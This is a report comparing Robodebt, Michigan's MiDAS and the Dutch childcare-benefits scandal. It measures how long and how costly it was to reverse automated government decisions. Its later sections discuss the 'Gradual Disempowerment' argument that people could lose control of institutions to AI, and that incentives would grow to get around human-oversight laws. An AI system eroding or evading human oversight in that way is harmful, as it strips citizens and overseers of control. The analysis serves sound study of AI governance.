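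Stopping the letters would hurt workers. The ATO estimates that employers fail to pay more than A$7 billion of about A$120 billion in superannuation each year. Mismatches may become more frequent, because since July 2026 employers have had to pay superannuation soon after each payday. An employer who pays fortnightly now has 26 deadlines a year instead of four. *ATO clarifies compliance approach for incoming Payday Super regime* (Brownlee, 2026) reports that an ATO deputy commissioner promised in May not to act on every discrepancy. The ATO could test the comparison with Robodebt by checking a random sample of its letters and publishing how many were wrong.

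### What AI may do at Services Australia

Services Australia's *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* says that the agency does not use AI to process claims and that a human makes the final decision when AI assists with other work. This promise does not cover ordinary automation, which processes some basic claims with predictable outcomes, according to the agency's *Automation and Artificial Intelligence (AI) use*. Nobody needs to sign off on each of these decisions.

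The distinction is reasonable for simple benefit grants, where a mistake in the rules is easy to reproduce and correct. It offers less protection against another Robodebt, which also used ordinary automation.

According to Information Age's *Centrelink defends AI pilots*, the agency tried using a machine learning model to search a backlog of potential debts for those likely to end with a finding that the person owed nothing, around 7 per cent of determinations. It gave these cases to junior staff because they were among the easiest to resolve.

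Unlike Robodebt's software, the model in this trial only chose which officer reviewed a case and when. If it wrongly predicted that a person owed nothing, a junior officer could still find a debt. If it missed someone who owed nothing, that person might wait longer for an officer to clear them. The model could still influence results if staff came to assume that every case it hadn't selected was a real debt, so the agency would need to check how often officers disagreed with it.

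A second trial tested technology for detecting identity thieves trying to redirect people's payments. Officials said in February 2025 that the technology was a "long, long way" from being ready for use, according to iTnews' *Services Australia describes fraud, debt-related machine learning use cases*. The minister's Independent Advisory Board (2026) recorded that a year later the agency was introducing AI tools for staff and consulting employees about them.

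### Michigan: people decide, but software can stop payments

Michigan banned computer-only fraud findings at the end of 2016. A year later the legislature cut the penalty to the amount of the overpayment for a first fraud finding, and to one and a half times that amount for later ones. For Patti Jo Cahoo, whom the state said it had overpaid by US$7,095, the penalty for a first finding would fall from US$28,380 to US$7,095.

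These limits apply to findings of fraud, but an agency can also withhold money before making a finding. In the spring of 2020, criminals were filing claims in other people's names, and Michigan's agency used automated flags to stop payments on hundreds of thousands of accounts until claimants verified their identity. A hold carries no penalty or accusation of intent, and it can prevent a large theft. But a genuine claimant loses her income immediately, whereas MiDAS often demanded money back months or years after paying it.

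The pandemic also led to a new dispute, in which claimants sued the agency for demanding repayment before it had dealt with their protests and appeals. In 2024 the state agreed to settle for US$55 million, more than the refunds and class action settlement over MiDAS combined. The ban on computer-only fraud findings could not prevent this dispute, because an agency can wrongly collect a debt whether a person or a computer calculated it.

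The ban also limits any AI model the agency adopts. A model could flag a claim or summarise a file, but an employee would still have to make the fraud finding.

### The Netherlands: more oversight of the same allowance

In July 2020 the Dutch parliament added a hardship clause to the allowance law. The clause lets officials depart from a rule when its effects would be seriously unfair. It is the most direct protection against another all-or-nothing repayment demand, because it applies whether software or an official calculates the amount.

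The Dutch government opened its public Algorithm Register in December 2022, but agencies initially had no legal duty to use it. The following month the data protection authority set up a department to coordinate the supervision of algorithms. A register entry can show that a system exists and which data it uses, but outsiders usually can't test a system from its description. Journalists could measure the bias in Rotterdam's model only because they had obtained the model itself.

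The European Union's AI Act classes AI that helps public authorities grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits as high-risk, and requires human oversight and testing. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them. The Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. It would probably have applied to the self-learning risk model from the Dutch benefits affair, but not to a program that calculated all-or-nothing repayments.

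The allowance still works as an advance based on estimates. In its July 2026 letter, the Ministerie van Financiën acknowledges that parents and other recipients still face many large repayment demands, and says a major reform will not happen soon. Earlier cabinets planned to pay childcare providers directly from 2025, then postponed the change to 2027 and later to 2029. A fixed payment that does not depend on income would remove one of the main reasons for reclaiming money from parents.

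Dienst Toeslagen, the allowances agency, had hoped to try a simpler approach in 2026, letting recipients choose to receive only 80 per cent of their advance. For example, a mother expecting €10,000 would get €8,000 during the year. If her final entitlement was €9,000, the agency would pay her another €1,000 instead of asking for €1,000 back. In a laboratory experiment with an adjustable advance, about 68 per cent of participants chose to lower theirs, to 75 per cent on average.

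The ministry has shelved the trial because the option was hard to build into the existing systems and other work took priority. The agency has found it easier to add automation that identifies people who are missing out on allowances. Each week its app notifies about 2,500 people who receive rent allowance that they may also qualify for healthcare allowance, and about 400 of them then log in to the application website. The software compares records, as it does when checking for overpayments, but a wrong match here wastes only a few minutes of the recipient's time.

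## What do these cases show about whether delegation can be reversed?

Refunding most of the Robodebt money was quicker than building the scheme. Australia took 18 months to get Robodebt fully running and less than ten months after the halt to refund most of the money. But individually assessed compensation payments are due to start only in mid-2028. If reversal is measured to that date, it will have taken more than five times as long as the build.

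### Comparing the time

| | Robodebt | MiDAS fraud findings | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval to full operation | 18 months | about 2 years | no single project to time |
| Halt to refunds | 9½ months, for 86% of the work | 2 years | about 6 years, for nearly all integral assessments |
| Halt to final payment | at least 8½ years | about 8½ years | at least 8 years |

Robodebt's last figure runs to mid-2028, when the individually assessed payments are due to start, so the final payment will come later. The Michigan build time is approximate and covers the whole platform, which did much more than find fraud. Michigan's last figure runs to the court's approval of the class action settlement. The Dutch figures start from the October 2019 court ruling, and the last one assumes the government meets its goal of making every parent an offer by the end of 2027. Many Dutch parents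 received the €30,000 minimum years before the assessments were finished.

One simple measure is the time from the halt to a chosen endpoint, divided by the time from approval to full operation. A ratio above 1 means that reversing the delegation took longer than putting it in place, which is hysteresis.

- Robodebt, to the main refunds: 9.5 ÷ 18 months = about 0.5
- Robodebt, to the start of individually assessed payments in mid-2028: 103 ÷ 18 months = about 5.7
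- MiDAS, to the end of the re-review: 24 ÷ 24 months = about 1
- MiDAS, to approval of the settlement: 101 ÷ 24 months = about 4

Australia and Michigan could therefore return most of the money about as fast as they had built the systems, or faster, but compensating people for the consequences took several times longer.

Robodebt's ratio is also high because the government built the scheme too fast. The royal commission found that the development time was too short for such a large and complex scheme. If the department had spent another year testing averaging and getting proper legal advice, the build would have taken 30 months and the ratio would have fallen from 5.7 to 3.4. More likely, the advice would have ended the scheme before it started. Some of the time spent unwinding Robodebt went on checks that the department had skipped.

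### Comparing the money

The government budgeted for Robodebt to save A$4.772 billion between 2014–15 and 2021–22, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). It saved an estimated A$406 million, less than a tenth of that. Building, running, suspending and winding back the scheme cost A$971 million, which left a net loss of A$565 million. The class action settlement of 2026 raises the loss to about A$1.1 billion.

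A cost ratio divides the cost of unwinding a system by the saving it promised. Robodebt's ratio can only be a range, because the A$971 million covers building and running the scheme as well as unwinding it. The two class action settlements and the royal commission cost about A$690 million, which is the lower estimate of the unwinding cost. Adding the whole A$971 million gives an upper estimate of A$1.66 billion, which may count some items twice. Both estimates leave out refunds.

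| Unwinding cost divided by | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Savings budgeted for the whole scheme (A$4.77 billion) | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Savings expected from the 2015 package (A$1.7 billion) | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| Savings delivered (A$0.41 billion) | 1.7 | 4.1 |

The reversal looks cheap in the first row only because the promised savings were so unrealistic. The second row is based on a package that also contained other measures, and Field puts its expected savings slightly lower, at A$1.5 billion. The third row is the most informative because it shows that unwinding Robodebt cost more than the scheme saved.

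Even the upper estimate is incomplete because it omits any valid debts the government gave up when it closed the unfinished reviews. The royal commission also did not try to measure the scheme's wider harm to the economy and society, as the prime minister noted in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*.

The same ratio can't be calculated for the other two cases. MiDAS ran the whole unemployment system, so its savings can't be assigned to fraud findings alone. Michigan newspapers reported that it cost about US$47 million. The refunds and the class action settlement came to almost as much, not including the cost of the staff who re-reviewed the findings. In the Netherlands, much of the damage came from a strict reading of the law rather than from a project to save money. The €11.6 billion set aside for the recovery is about €265,000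 for each parent recognised by the end of 2025, although it also pays for children, former partners and thousands of officials.

### The argument that delegation could become irreversible

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of their institutions without any AI system seizing power. In their account, governments and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, serve in armies and staff offices, and citizens could refuse. If AI did most of this work, governments would have less reason to look after people. The paper compares such governments to states funded by oil revenue, which tend to be less answerable to their citizens because they depend less on taxing them.

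Several parts of this argument concern whether a government could change its mind:

1. People and employers stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over, even before the machines arrive.
2. Institutions that rely on AI outperform those that don't, so going back becomes expensive.
3. AI decisions become too complex for people to review without the help of more AI.
4. People whom the government no longer needs lose their leverage to object.

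Each change makes the others harder to resist. For example, voters might ask the government to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from AI could use their wealth to influence the government. Kulveit and colleagues still think people can intervene now. But they expect laws requiring human oversight to be mostly stopgaps, because the incentive to get around them grows as automation becomes more valuable.

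### Did the skills disappear?

Denmark fits the first step best because its tax agency cut debt collectors before the software meant to replace them was working. Michigan also cut jobs around the time it introduced MiDAS.

Australia is a counterexample because it still had hundreds of compliance officers who could sort the debts. Robodebt even increased the need for staff, because its online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary workers to handle enquiries.

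These cases show what happens when an agency dismisses or keeps its staff. They provide little evidence about skills fading over a generation. Robodebt lasted about four years and MiDAS issued automatic fraud findings for less than two, so most of the officials who had done the work before were still of working age.

A government can preserve human decisions as well as human skills. In 2020 the UK's exam boards withdrew grades that an algorithm had adjusted and used the grades teachers had already given. They did this within days because nobody had to reassess the students. Australia had no such decisions to return to, because officers had never established what most people with averaged debts had earned.

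### Could the institutions manage without the software?

There is stronger evidence that governments come to depend on these systems. After Michigan ended automatic fraud findings, it took another 11 years to stop using the platform through which it paid benefits.

Contracts can also make it hard to abandon an automated system. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) reports that Indiana's contract still bound the state when its new welfare system did not work as promised. Los Angeles County had an easier choice because it was only piloting a commercial system that scored families for child welfare risk. It dropped the system when it could not see how the factors affected a family's score.

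Robodebt created another kind of dependence, on savings that the government had already included in its budgets. Officials knew that ministers wanted the savings, and cancelling the scheme would have left a gap in the budget. This pressure did not depend on the software working well, and the government defended the scheme for years even though it delivered less than a tenth of the expected savings.

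Kulveit and colleagues' argument relies heavily on competition, which these cases can't test. A company that insists on human decisions may lose customers to a faster rival, but a person on unemployment benefit can't take her claim to another welfare agency. Australia's penalty system for jobseekers does support their doubts about oversight laws, but it shows that such a law can fail without anyone needing an incentive to evade it. The law had been changed to give officials a choice, and the software didn't apply the change because two agencies had misunderstood it.

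### Could people still find the mistake?

A lawyer could check Robodebt's averaging with a calculator. The averaging also produced identical earnings for each fortnight, which later helped staff find the affected debts. MiDAS was harder to examine. According to Carr, lawyers found that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for the fraud accusations. But because MiDAS applied fixed rules, reviewers could identify a common error, which was averaging quarterly wages.

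If a learned model had instead used hundreds of facts about each person to estimate their fortnightly income, some estimates would have been right and others wrong, with no visible pattern to separate them. The government could still have refunded everyone whose debt the model had calculated. To refund only the wrong debts, it would have had to investigate each one, a process more like the Dutch recovery than the Australian refund.

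The Dutch risk-scoring cases show that secrecy can either hinder or help a challenge to an automated system. Outsiders needed a copy of Rotterdam's model to measure its bias, but the secrecy around SyRI helped the claimants win. A court can stop a system because nobody can check it, without first determining whether its results are wrong.

### Did the people affected lose their leverage?

Welfare recipients had little leverage to begin with. They pay less tax than most people, and a government does not need their labour the way it needs soldiers or officials. In this respect they were already close to the position Kulveit and colleagues fear everyone could end up in.

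Very few people overturned a Robodebt through the ordinary appeal system. Terry Carney, who had decided Robodebt cases as a tribunal member, told the University of Sydney (2023) that the tribunal dealt with 0.05 per cent of the unlawful debts, which would be about 260. That figure may be too low, since the Ombudsman counted about 1,400 people whose tribunal challenges to averaged debts had not fully succeeded. But 1,400 people is still less than 0.3 per cent of the number of averaged debts.

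The recipients eventually won because others could act for them. Victoria Legal Aid brought test cases, journalists kept reporting, and opposition politicians promised a royal commission, which they set up after winning the 2022 election. None of this depended on the government needing the recipients' work or taxes, so they still had some power without that leverage.

People targeted by Robodebt probably waited longer for relief because the government needed them less than it needed employers. The tax office paused its disputed letters to employers far sooner than the government stopped Robodebt, although by then officials could also learn from Robodebt.

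### What wider studies add

Redden and colleagues found 61 cancelled or paused government systems in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand, the UK and the US. They asked experts and searched public sources, mostly in 2020.

| Stage at which the system ended | Number |
|---|---|
| Development | 3 |
| After a pilot | 9 |
| After regular use began | 31 |
| Banned or suspended in advance | 18 |

Only the 31 systems in regular use resemble Robodebt or MiDAS. A city that bans a tool before using it has no delegation to reverse, and many of the advance bans concerned police use of facial recognition. Critical press coverage preceded the end of 17 of the 31 systems, and government reviews or legal action helped end 18, with some systems counted in both groups.

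The most common factor in decisions to stop using a system was the government's own concern about whether it worked, which played a part in 31 of the 61 cases. The German state of Baden-Württemberg, for instance, tested predictive policing for four years, paid for an independent review and decided not to continue. This is more encouraging than Robodebt, where officials concealed their doubts.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms in companies and governments. The owners had abandoned 24 of the systems, most of them by choice, and 16 were still in use. One of the 16 was a Jordanian system for choosing which poor families receive cash. Officials there refused to disclose the indicators it used.

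Stopping a system took much longer, often several years, when a court or regulator had to force its owner to do so. In Idaho, after an algorithm cut disabled people's home care, their lawyers spent about 2,000 hours on the case and more than US$40,000 on experts.

Johnson and colleagues also found that most owners who abandoned a system already in use never reconsidered its past decisions or paid compensation. Employers did not look again at rejected job applications, and a child welfare agency did not reopen closed investigations. Arkansas paid US$460,000 to three people whose care an algorithm had cut, while hundreds of others got nothing.

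The long reversals in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands are therefore unusual partly because those governments tried to repair the damage. An employer that stops using a hiring algorithm and ignores everyone the algorithm wrongly rejected would have a time ratio near zero. A low ratio can mean that a system was easy to reverse or that nobody tried to repair the damage.

Johnson and colleagues write that the Dutch government paid €30,000 to families whom an algorithm had falsely accused of fraud, but they leave out the officials and the repayment rule that caused much of the harm. Redden and colleagues count MiDAS among the cancelled systems, although Michigan had stopped only its automatic fraud findings.

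### Why the known cases may mislead

Neither study can show how often governments succeed in taking decisions back. Suppose 100 government automated systems cause serious harm, outsiders discover 40 of them, and campaigns end 24 of those 40. Researchers who study the discovered cases will find that 60 per cent ended, the same share as in Johnson and colleagues' sample. But only 24 per cent of all the harmful systems have ended, and nobody is campaigning against the 60 that outsiders haven't discovered.

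Court cases have the same problem. Redden and colleagues found ten legal challenges, eight of which had succeeded. But they were looking for cancelled systems, so they would rarely have found a challenge that failed and left a system running.

People are also more likely to discover obvious mistakes. Someone who receives a debt based on income she never earned knows that something is wrong, but someone whose application a system ranks slightly too low may never find out. The known reversals therefore probably overrepresent simple systems with obvious errors, which are also the easiest to challenge and correct.

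The three main cases are also limited because each system handled a narrow set of decisions, while judges, journalists and members of parliament still did their own work. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned about a society in which AI also drafts laws, helps decide court cases and produces much of the news. No case here shows what would happen if the institutions that stopped Robodebt depended on similar systems themselves.

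*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch systems show that governments can interrupt the use of a particular system. But they don't show a general retreat from automation, since Australia later automated funding decisions in aged care.

### The optimistic and pessimistic readings

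An optimist can point out that all three governments stopped the disputed practice, and that stopping took days or weeks once someone with authority decided to act. The years of delay before then came mainly from officials who did not want to stop. The years after were spent mostly on compensating people, which would also have been slow if officials had caused the same harm by hand. The Dutch repayment rule is good evidence for this, because much of the harm it caused needed no algorithm. On this reading, the decisions were easy to reverse, and the lasting damage came from making so many bad ones.

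A pessimist can reply that these were easy cases. The systems were new, their errors were fairly simple, and many experienced staff were still available. Courts and newspapers could investigate without using the same software. Even so, internal safeguards failed, repairs took most of a decade, and Michigan could not replace its platform for 11 years. Australia also abandoned part of the work instead of handing it back to officials, by refunding the debts and closing the remaining reviews. If governments struggled this much with simple systems, they could find it impossible to take back many connected functions after decades of relying on AI.

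Both readings fit the record, but they have different implications for systems that governments have used for longer and for more purposes. The pessimist expects the time and cost ratios to rise with each year of use and each additional function that depends on the system, while the optimist expects them to depend mainly on how many people the system harmed and how badly.

Testing whether delegation can be reversed would require choosing systems from a complete public register when they start and following them whether or not they cause a scandal. Each year, the agency using a system could have staff decide a random sample of cases without the software. Suppose ten officers need two weeks to decide 200 files in the first year. If a similar team ten years later needs the same time and makes no more mistakes on files with known answers, the agency has kept the skill, though it might still have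 too few people to take the work back. If the team needs five weeks and makes twice as many mistakes, the agency is losing its ability to take the work back, even if the software has never failed.
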